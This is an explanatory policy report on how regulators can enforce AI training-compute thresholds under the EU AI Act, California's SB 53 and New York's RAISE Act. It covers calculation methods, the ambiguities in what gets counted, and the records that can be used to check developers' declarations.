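# Enforcing compute thresholds: what regulators need to know and how they can check training compute at home and abroad

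## Compute thresholds and what it takes to enforce them

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which the developer of an AI model takes on legal duties. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The main threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York have set theirs ten times higher. Depending on the law, a developer above the threshold must notify an authority, test the model and reduce its risks, publish a safety plan or report serious incidents.

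These duties depend on how much compute was used to train a model, which outsiders cannot determine from the finished model. The developer knows the figure or can work it out, and a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing capacity) may know part of it. The regulator initially has no such information, so enforcement largely consists of getting the figure to the regulator in a form that the regulator has reason to believe.

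### Training runs, chips and data centres

An AI model consists of a very large set of numerical values, its parameters. In a training run, computers pass data through the model and adjust the parameters a little at a time, often for weeks or months. Developers usually begin with one long run on a huge amount of data (pre-training), then use shorter rounds to improve particular skills and shape the model's behaviour (post-training). Training compute is the total number of operations the computers perform in this process.

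That total differs from the speed of the machines, which engineers measure in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the A100, an older Nvidia AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. In a week at that speed, one A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. A run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore occupy about 53,000 of these chips for a week.

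In practice it would occupy more, because chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked figures indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At full speed, those chips would have performed between 6 and 7 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains a large public database of training compute, estimates that the run actually used about 2.1 × 10^25, roughly a third of that. The share of the theoretical peak that a run achieves is called its utilisation, and calculating FLOP from the number of chips and days requires knowing or assuming it.

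Lawmakers have used both measures. US Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in 2023, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered large computing clusters, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) puts the threshold for these at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would need less than twelve days to reach 10^26 operations. The cluster rule applied regardless of how owners used their machines, whereas a training threshold applies only once someone has used machines to train a model.

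The largest AI data centres are hard to hide. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, built for Anthropic by Amazon at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. Analysts commonly measure mixed fleets of chips in "H100-equivalents". But the size of a developer's fleet is a poor guide to what the developer has trained. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, and that one million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4. OpenAI also uses its chips to answer queries from around a billion people. A regulator who knows only the size of such a fleet can tell that the company could have crossed a threshold many times over, but not which of its models did.

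### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Legislators who want to single out the most powerful models need a quantity to write into the law. Engineers can count training compute, and they can estimate it before the run begins, when nobody can yet test what the model is able to do. Compute also tracks capability to a useful degree, because researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the size of its errors. Cost rises with compute as well. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model at tens of millions of dollars, so a threshold at that level spares small firms without a separate exemption. Heim and Koessler add that outside parties such as cloud providers can verify the figure without learning a developer's secrets. Such verification was only a possibility when they wrote, and how far it is possible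 today is a large part of the enforcement problem.

Critics object that training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability and is getting worse. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that if a model that answers in one pass needs 10^26 FLOP of training to reach a capability, a model that does more computing per use might need only 10^24. Specialised models raise a similar difficulty. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for that classification even though ESM3, a biology model, was trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

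Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy. They argue that a threshold should serve as a first filter for deciding which developers a regulator examines more closely, and that tests of the model should then determine what its developer has to do. EU law roughly follows this pattern. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none. Under this approach, a mistake about a model's compute is less serious, provided that the regulator has some other way of noticing the model. Where the threshold alone determines whether the law covers a model, as it largely does in the American state laws, a wrong figure can leave a model entirely unregulated by that law.

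### The thresholds in December 2026

| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as read in the Commission's guidelines | 10^23 FLOP | Indicates a "general-purpose AI model", if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk": notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | Same dates |
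| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | "Frontier model": safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | "Frontier model": transparency and incident reports; further duties for large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The 10^25 threshold has more legal weight than the 10^23 figure because it is in the Act itself, while the 10^23 figure comes from guidelines that do not bind the courts. The European Commission describes the lower figure as indicative, since a model above it may be too narrow to count as general-purpose and a model below it may still be general enough. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the 10^25 threshold. Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with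 the Act. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, it postponed many rules for high-risk uses of AI but kept the original timetable for general-purpose models, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains.

New York applies a revenue test in addition to its compute threshold. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the heavier duties, including registration and a public safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The state has already opened its registration portal. Illinois has passed a comparable law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, adds independent audits of safety compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that thresholds in proposed international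 agreements range from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP.

The United States has no federal compute threshold. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and his administration has since tried to remove state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. A White House framework followed in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that would treat some state laws as pre-empted, or displaced by federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute and that the California and New York laws stand.

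Congress may change that. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would cover developers training models above 10^26 operations, the same threshold the states use. Its original text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in November one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline, but not yet the full text, of a version that would let stricter state laws survive. If either version passes, the 10^26 threshold will probably remain, whoever enforces it.

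### How many models are above the lines

Epoch AI has the fullest public count of models above compute thresholds, but it is becoming outdated. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models probably above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP as of mid-2025. Developers announced about two models of that size a month during 2024, so even at an unchanged pace the number would have roughly doubled by now.

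The same list has numerical estimates above 10^26 for two models, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26, a much less certain estimate). Epoch AI has added Grok 4, which at about 5 × 10^26 is the largest training run it knows of. In 2025 Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. The small number of confirmed cases may be due as much to limited disclosure by developers as to how few such models they have trained.

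These are mostly outsiders' estimates, and Epoch grades only nine of the 33 as high-precision. Where a developer has published too little, Epoch's analysts often infer training compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When they try this method on models whose compute they know, it is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They based their estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on comments about cost, and its range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 covers nearly the whole gap between the European threshold and the American ones. Their figure for Mistral Large, inferred from its training cost and a cloud company's prices, is 1.1 × 10^25, just a tenth above the EU threshold. Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but Epoch cannot rule out that they are above it. A regulator can use estimates like these to decide which companies to ask, but they would be thin evidence that a particular company had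 broken the law.

### Four questions for a regulator

The regulator therefore has to ask the developer for a declaration of its training compute and the method used to calculate it. *Thomson* is a small example, although its developers published their calculation in a technical paper and did not file it with an authority. *Thomson* (2026) reports that the larger of two language models took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, using roughly 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s, equivalent to a little over 500 chips running for a week. The developers used the methods in the EU's guidelines and concluded that they were well under 10^25 FLOP.

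Their total covers several stages of training but excludes 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP for an earlier model, which they list separately. Including it would make no difference here. For a developer near the threshold, however, it could matter a good deal whether the total includes failed experiments, generating data with other models, or later rounds of post-training. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that the exact counting method was not critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold each year. That is reasonable for a model far above the threshold, but less so for one only 10% above it.

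The paper's figures can be used to check the declaration. Even if every chip had worked at its theoretical peak for all of those hours, the total would have been only 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP. A regulator who trusts the chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour) therefore doesn't need to trust the developers' utilisation figure. The regulator still needs a reason to trust the chip-hours, such as a cloud provider's bills.

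A developer's declaration can be accurate but incomplete if it omits chips or training runs. Checking the declared run will not reveal these omissions. Completeness is harder to verify than accuracy because the regulator has to look for evidence without knowing where it is or whether it exists.

Finally, the regulator must be able to reach the party concerned. A model sold in Paris may come from a developer in one country that rented chips in another from a company based in a third. The EU and New York both apply their laws to developers headquartered elsewhere, but that doesn't guarantee they can get records from those developers or their cloud providers.

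At present, the answers to all these questions come mainly from developers. National Law Review advises companies to prepare for the RAISE Act by writing their own memorandum on whether it covers them, including their "computing assumptions". In April 2026, Ansari surveyed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on compute figures reported by developers. The American arrangement was the revoked executive order, and the British scheme is voluntary. None of the three had an independent technical way to check whether a reported figure was accurate, whether a developer had disclosed every relevant run, or whether anyone had stayed under a threshold by spreading training across several places.

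## What counts as training compute

To report its training compute, a developer first has to decide which computations to count. The EU's rules on this are much more detailed than California's and appear in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025.

That text still applies in December 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, but this is probably a mistake for 2025, since the European Commission's download page still offered the 2025 text after that date. The 10^25 FLOP threshold has not changed either, although the Commission can adjust it. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research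 Centre. They thought the current figure would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

The Commission raised the lower figure from 10^22 FLOP in the consultation draft to 10^23 in the final guidelines (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). It did so after deciding that the smallest models in its sample, which universities and research non-profits had trained, were not typical of those the Act should cover.

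### The EU definition

"Training compute" has two meanings in the guidelines, so one model can have two correct totals under the same law. To check whether a model passes 10^23 FLOP, a developer counts only the compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the developer counts "cumulative" training compute, which is broader. A recital (one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act) describes this as the computation used across activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The European Commission reads this as a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

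The count begins with the large pre-training run, so small trial runs before it normally fall outside. It continues after release, because the Commission treats everything the developer later does to the model as part of the same model's life. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses 6 × 10^23 on each update. The fourth update takes the total to 1.04 × 10^25, and the company has to notify the Commission even though no single step was large enough to require it. The recital's phrase "prior to deployment" does not fit this reading well, and a developer could cite it to justify leaving out updates made after release.

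### Two ways to calculate the total

The first method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the number of seconds they ran, H the theoretical peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer calculates C for each period and adds the results.

One of the European Commission's examples is an image generator with a billion parameters, whose documentation lists 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. Chip-hours combine N and L, and 200,000 hours are 7.2 × 10^8 seconds. At a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s, that would come to 2.16 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation, which gives 1.08 × 10^23, and rounded this to 10^23. This puts the model almost exactly on the lower EU threshold, but the result depends on the assumed utilisation. At 40%, the total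 would be 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, clearly below the threshold.

The second method starts from the model's design. Training consists of forward passes, in which the model turns an input into a prediction, and backward passes, in which the computer works out how to adjust each parameter. The developer multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each. For ordinary large language models there is a shortcut:

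C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training (a token is a word or a piece of one). The 6 is there because each token requires about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, the Commission's calculation is 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another of its examples has only 600 million parameters but used more compute, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. D counts a token every time the model processes it, so a third model that went through the same 61 billion tokens 164 times has a D of about 10 trillion.

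The shortcut works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, so putting their full parameter count into the formula would greatly overstate their training compute. Outsiders may not even know how many tokens a model was trained on. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research-information institute, told the Commission during the consultation that parameter counts are usually easy to find, but token counts are much harder to find.

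Developers also have to take care with number formats. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* recommends the same. The Forum is an industry body set up by leading AI companies, whose models these rules cover. Many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that trained in 8-bit but used the 16-bit peak speed in the hardware formula could report about half the true total.

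A developer that calculates training compute from how busy its chips were could overstate the legal total. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. Chip measurements include this repeated work, but the Commission and the Forum both exclude it, the Forum because it does not add to the model's capability. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, which would overstate the total by a third.

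Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with wide variation. They recommended that developers report both figures and that the regulator use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If one method gives 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.19 × 10^25, a typical gap, the geometric mean is just over 10^25. The Commission instead lets developers choose any method, so a developer could report only the lower figure if it honestly thought that figure accurate enough.

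### The 30% margin

The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so it can follow the instructions honestly and still report a figure below the 10^25 threshold for a model that is above it. Likewise, a developer that reports slightly more than 10^25 may have a model below the threshold.

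This overlap covers every reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate for Mistral Large, 1.1 × 10^25, falls inside it.

The margin does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. The Act's presumption of systemic risk depends on the compute a developer used, and a developer whose first estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its actual and expected use. The guidelines are unclear about what a developer should do when its range includes the threshold. Under them, a developer should give notice before training ends if it can reasonably foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely". A developer with an estimate of 9 × 10^24 and an uncertainty of 30% would find it hard to call crossing unlikely, but it could still point out that its best estimate was below the threshold.

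The Commission allows the 30% margin because precise estimates can be hard to obtain, for example while training is still under way. That is a good reason before a run, but afterwards the developer should know how many tokens it used and how long its chips ran, so 30% looks generous for a final figure. Other proposals are stricter about what a developer may simplify. The Frontier Model Forum would accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would excuse developers from tracking minor operations in detail if these came to less than 20% of the total.

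They consider such errors tolerable because thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten, so even mistaking a run of 2 × 10^25 for one of 4 × 10^25 would not change much. That reasoning does not help an official who has to decide about a developer at 9 × 10^24.

### Synthetic data, parent models and merged models

Synthetic data is training data that an AI model has generated. If it is not publicly accessible, the European Commission counts the forward passes that produced it, including those for data the developer threw away. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the forward passes for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10.

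Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 400 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to generate 5 trillion tokens. That is 40% of the EU threshold, and the figure is the same even if the developer keeps only a tenth of the text.

Compute used to generate synthetic data does not count if the data is publicly accessible. The Commission excludes it because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data, which makes sense for a company that downloads it along with the rest of the internet. As worded, though, the exclusion also applies to a company that generated the data itself, so the developer in the example could publish its data set and subtract the whole 4 × 10^24 from its total.

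Failed experiments do not count either, if their only benefit was what the staff learned from them. This exclusion covers research into better training techniques and failed attempts to generate synthetic data, if the developer discards the results. A failed attempt can be hard to tell from a rejected sample. If a developer generates 90 poor samples, changes the instructions and then generates 10 good ones, it could call the first 90 a failed experiment and count only the last 10, even though the chips would have done the same work as in the Commission's example.

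A similar question comes up when a developer trains several versions of one pre-trained model and abandons all but one. The Frontier Model Forum would exclude the compute used for the abandoned versions. The Commission's annex has no specific rule for them, and a developer would presumably class them with failed experiments.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent". The Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent, so a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP stays below the threshold even if its parent took 5 × 10^26. Compute used to run the parent may count, however. If the parent writes private training text for the smaller model, the rule on synthetic data applies. In some forms of distillation, the parent supplies its probabilities for each possible next token. Erben and colleagues list this step among the processes a developer should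 count, and the Commission's general rule suggests the same, although the annex does not mention it.

The rules treat merging the opposite way. A developer that combines the parameters of existing models, for example by averaging them, must count the compute that went into all of them. The same applies if it uses an old model's parameters as the starting point for a new one. Averaging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Erben and colleagues note, however, that merging does not increase capabilities in proportion to compute. The compute count can therefore overstate a merged model's capabilities and understate a distilled model's. The Commission can correct the understatement by designating a distilled model as posing systemic risk, but only if it notices the model.

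### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers rely on this method to train models that reason through a problem before answering. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts, before any parameter changes, which raises the question of whether to count it as training compute.

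The annex does not mention these attempts by name. The most natural reading is that they count towards the 10^25 threshold, since they are private synthetic data used to train the model and clearly contribute to its capabilities. Erben and colleagues explicitly say that such attempts should count, and treat them as contributing directly to parameter updates because they depend on the model's current state. Whether they count towards the lower figure of 10^23 depends on whether the Commission interprets "directly" the same way.

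Producing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on it takes about six. If the developer generates ten attempts of the same length for each one it trains on, generation takes about 20 operations for every six used in training. A developer that applied the 6 × P × D formula only to the attempts it trained on would miss about three-quarters of the compute.

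Scoring the model's attempts takes more compute, and some developers train a separate reward model to do it. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models but does not say whether running them counts. Tests that only measure the finished model, including tests that try to make it misbehave, do not count.

These questions had little practical importance when the EU drafted the Act. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training then made up 90–99% of training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of fine-tuning on Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1% of the compute used for its pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, they estimate that post-training made up about 20% of the total, and say they probably would not have anticipated such a shift a year earlier. With a share that large, leaving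 most of the reinforcement learning out of the count could put a model below the threshold when it would otherwise be above it.

### Changes made by another company

A company that modifies another company's model takes on the duties of a provider (EU law's term for the developer responsible for a model on the EU market) only if the change is significant. As a guide, the European Commission treats a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original posed systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission accepts that few modifications are this large today and describes the rule as mainly for the future.

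The EU's rule is relative because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. Retraining on a given amount of new data takes ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many parameters. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used a fixed figure instead. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. For an original model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly as much as Grok 4, the EU's threshold is 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than five times the SB 1047 figure.

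A company modifying a model often does not know how much compute went into it. If the company cannot estimate the figure either, the Commission uses the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the cutoff for the modification is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For a model the size of Grok 4, that is a fiftieth of the cutoff based on the model's actual compute, so a company planning a large modification has good reason to find out the real figure.

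The one-third rule also leaves a gap for models just below the main threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. But the second company added only 31% of the original compute, less than one-third, and the first does not have to count work that others did independently. If the original developer had made the same change itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the change was significant, but neither company has a clear duty to notify it.

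### California's definition

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The definition does not mention synthetic data, distillation, reward models or failed experiments.

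| Compute spent on | FLOP | EU, 10^25 test | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.0 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes | Unclear |
| Training a reward model | 0.2 × 10^25 | No | Unclear |
| Failed experiments | 2.0 × 10^25 | No | Unclear |
| **Total** | | **1.05 × 10^26** | **9.0 × 10^25 to 1.27 × 10^26** |

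This model is far above the EU threshold on any reading. Whether it is above California's depends on what counts as part of the "original training run". If only the run itself counts, training used 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10% below the threshold, and the model is not a frontier model. If preparing the training data also counts, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The developer could therefore consistently report the higher figure in the EU and defend the lower one in California.

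The EU and California also differ on integer operations. The EU Act measures training compute only in floating-point operations, and the Commission's rule that operations count equally regardless of precision refers to floating-point numbers. A developer that did part of its training in integer arithmetic could argue for a lower total in the EU than in California.

California also has no one-third rule. Read literally, its law would require a company that lightly fine-tuned someone else's model of 10^26 operations to add the original run to its own work, which would put it above the threshold. In the EU, the same company would fall far short of becoming a provider. The California rule affects fewer companies than it might seem to, because most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The definition may also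 change, since the state's Department of Technology can advise the legislature on redefining which developers the law covers, according to another California Assembly analysis.

### Why vague counting rules weaken enforcement

To penalise a developer for failing to notify, the Commission would have to show that the model's total was above 10^25. Clear rules would limit the dispute to facts, such as how many chips ran and for how long. If the rules are vague, the developer could accept all the facts and still argue, for example, that its reinforcement learning attempts did not count towards the total. It might lose that argument, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

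Vague rules also make outside evidence less useful. A cloud provider's bill can show how many chip-hours a developer bought, but not how many went into failed experiments, so it gives the regulator only an upper limit on training compute. If that limit is 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer declares 9 × 10^24, the accuracy of the declaration depends on how the developer classified the rest, and most of the evidence for that is in the developer's own records.

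Any exclusion, even a clear one, gives developers a reason to move compute into the excluded category. They can publish synthetic data, or train a very large parent model for internal use and sell only its distilled descendants. Many would distill their models anyway because smaller models are cheaper to run, which makes it harder for a regulator to tell avoidance from ordinary engineering.

The European Commission defends flexibility on the grounds that training methods are too varied and change too quickly for a precise and exhaustive list. The history of reinforcement learning supports this. A list written in 2023 might well have omitted the compute used to generate a model's attempts during training, and developers could then have left out a growing share of the total without breaking the rules. With a broad principle, the Commission can at least argue that a new technique counts because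 it contributes to capabilities.

Erben and colleagues propose a rule that is general and easier to apply. A developer would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Reinforcement learning attempts clearly count. But the rule would exclude much of the synthetic data that the Commission includes, because a developer can generate a standard data set once and use it for many models.

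The Commission's broad principle seems right for techniques nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't justify leaving the treatment of known ones unsettled. The Commission could say in a few sentences how to treat reinforcement learning attempts, abandoned branches and estimates whose range includes the threshold. Developers have already had to answer these questions for themselves. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office expects developers to have checked by now whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk.

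## The information a regulator needs

A regulator cannot judge a total on its own. It has to know how the developer arrived at the figure, and it needs other figures to compare it with, preferably from someone other than the developer. These are the most useful records:

| Record | What it shows | Who holds it | Sensitivity | Possible second source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned and final totals, with method | Which side of the threshold the developer puts the model on, and what it counted | Developer | Low | A fresh calculation from the records below |
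| Type, number, place and owner of chips | The most computing the developer could have done, and whom else to ask | Developer, cloud provider, data-centre owner | Medium; locations matter for physical security | Chip sales records, rental contracts |
| Dates, chip-hours and utilisation | The total by the hardware method | Developer; a cloud provider has dates and chip-hours | Medium | Invoices, electricity use |
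| Parameters and training tokens | The total by the architecture method | Developer | High | Checkpoints for parameters, data-loading logs for tokens |
| Compute for synthetic data and reinforcement learning | Work that the pre-training figures leave out | Developer, or the company whose model generated the data | High | Generation logs, bills for use of another company's model |
| Origin of any reused weights | Whether earlier training belongs in the total | Developer, original developer | Low if the original is public, otherwise high | The original developer's documentation |
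| Saved checkpoints and logs | What happened during the run, step by step | Developer | Very high | Re-running parts of the training |
| Cloud invoices | Chip-hours bought | Cloud provider, developer | Medium; they contain prices | Bank payments, audited accounts |
| Electricity use | Whether the chips were busy, and roughly for how long | Data-centre operator, electricity supplier | Low to medium | Grid operator's meter |

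Weights are the model's parameters after training, and a checkpoint is a copy of them that the developer saves partway through a run.

The records that outsiders hold are mostly about hardware, and even these may be scarce. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that some developers run their own data centres. These developers may have no cloud invoices, which leaves the regulator with records of chip purchases and electricity bills.

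### Three levels of disclosure

At a minimum, a regulator can ask for just the total training compute and a description of how it was calculated. This commits the developer to a figure, and knowingly giving a false one carries a legal risk. The regulator can compare the figure with outside estimates, but these are often wrong by a factor of two, so the comparison would reveal only a gross understatement.

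Accounts that the regulator can check against one another are more useful. Parameter and token counts give one estimate of training compute, chip-hours and utilisation give another, and invoices limit how many chip-hours there can have been. A developer that wants to understate its compute then has to falsify several figures consistently, including some that other companies also hold.

The most detailed disclosure consists of records of the training run: checkpoints, time-stamped logs, the training code and the order in which the model processed its data. With these, technical staff could re-run short stretches of training to check whether one checkpoint produces the next.

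Regulators need the accounts as well as run records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking that a declared use of compute is accurate from checking that a known data centre had no other large uses, which it calls "compute accounting". A perfect log of a 20-day run helps with the first check but does not show what the same chips did for the rest of the year.

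### What developers tell the EU, and when

According to the European Commission, the EU notification should give the estimated total compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the developer estimated it, including any approximations. Developers submit the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

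The two-week deadline can start before training does. According to a recital in the Act, developers allocate computing capacity well in advance, so they can know early whether a model will cross the threshold. The Commission expects them to estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run. A developer that plans a run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP should notify the Commission within two weeks of making that estimate, even if training has not begun. If it plans 8 × 10^24 FLOP and decides halfway through to add enough data to reach 1.1 × 10^25, the two weeks start when it knows that the model will cross the threshold.

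Early notice gives the regulator a plan to compare with the final figure. It also lets the regulator ask the developer to keep records it might otherwise delete, such as measurements of how busy each chip was.

But the notification comes from the developers whose totals least need checking. A developer that notifies has accepted that its model is above the threshold, so an error in the figure rarely changes its duties. An error matters more when a developer puts its model at 9 × 10^24, because it then doesn't have to notify anyone. The Commission still expects that developer to document its assumptions, method and uncertainties, so a regulator should be able to ask for that record. The AI Office's first formal requests for information don't seem to have covered training compute. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists their subjects as security,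 external evaluations, monitoring, copyright and summaries of training data.

### What the Model Documentation Form adds

A developer's technical documentation contains more than the notification. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. It includes a Model Documentation Form, and signatories must have documented everything on it by the time they put a model on the EU market, whether or not the model is above 10^25 FLOP. They hand over the contents only when the AI Office requests them, and the AI Office can request only the items it strictly needs for the task at hand. National authorities have to go through the AI Office and receive less detail:

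| Item | For the AI Office | For national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days, at least one significant figure | A range, such as 1–3 months |
| Parameters | At least two significant figures | A range, such as 100–500 billion |
| Size of the training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure |
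| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, at least two significant figures | The same |

Developers also describe how they measured compute and energy, name any earlier general-purpose models they built on, and explain how they generated synthetic data.

This is enough for an official to do a basic check, within minutes, of whether a developer's figures are consistent. The sample values on the form include 7.3 × 10^10 parameters, 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and 400,000 A100-days plus 200,000 H100-days. The Commission did not mean them to describe a single model, but if a developer submitted them together, they would need explaining. Parameters and tokens would give only 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the declared total. The chips could have performed at most 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed, so the declared total would require 86% utilisation, far above the 50% that the Commission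 assumes in its own examples.

The form is less helpful near the threshold. A developer may round chip-days to one significant figure, so an entry of "3 × 10^5 H100-days" could mean anything from 250,000 to 350,000. At 40% utilisation, that is between 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that spans the threshold. The form also has a field for total parameters but none for the number a mixture-of-experts model uses per token, which the usual formula requires for such models.

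The energy figure is not always independent evidence. Developers that do not know their energy use may estimate it from their computing resources, and a figure derived from the declared compute can't confirm that compute. They may also enter "N/A" if a cloud or hardware company has not given them critical information. The Commission has ordered a study on measuring AI's energy use, which may lead to a common method. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that responses to the consultation will support a measurement framework.

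The form has no fields for the location or owner of the chips, the cloud provider, utilisation, or how the compute is split between pre-training, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The AI Office can ask for additional information, but only if it knows that it needs it.

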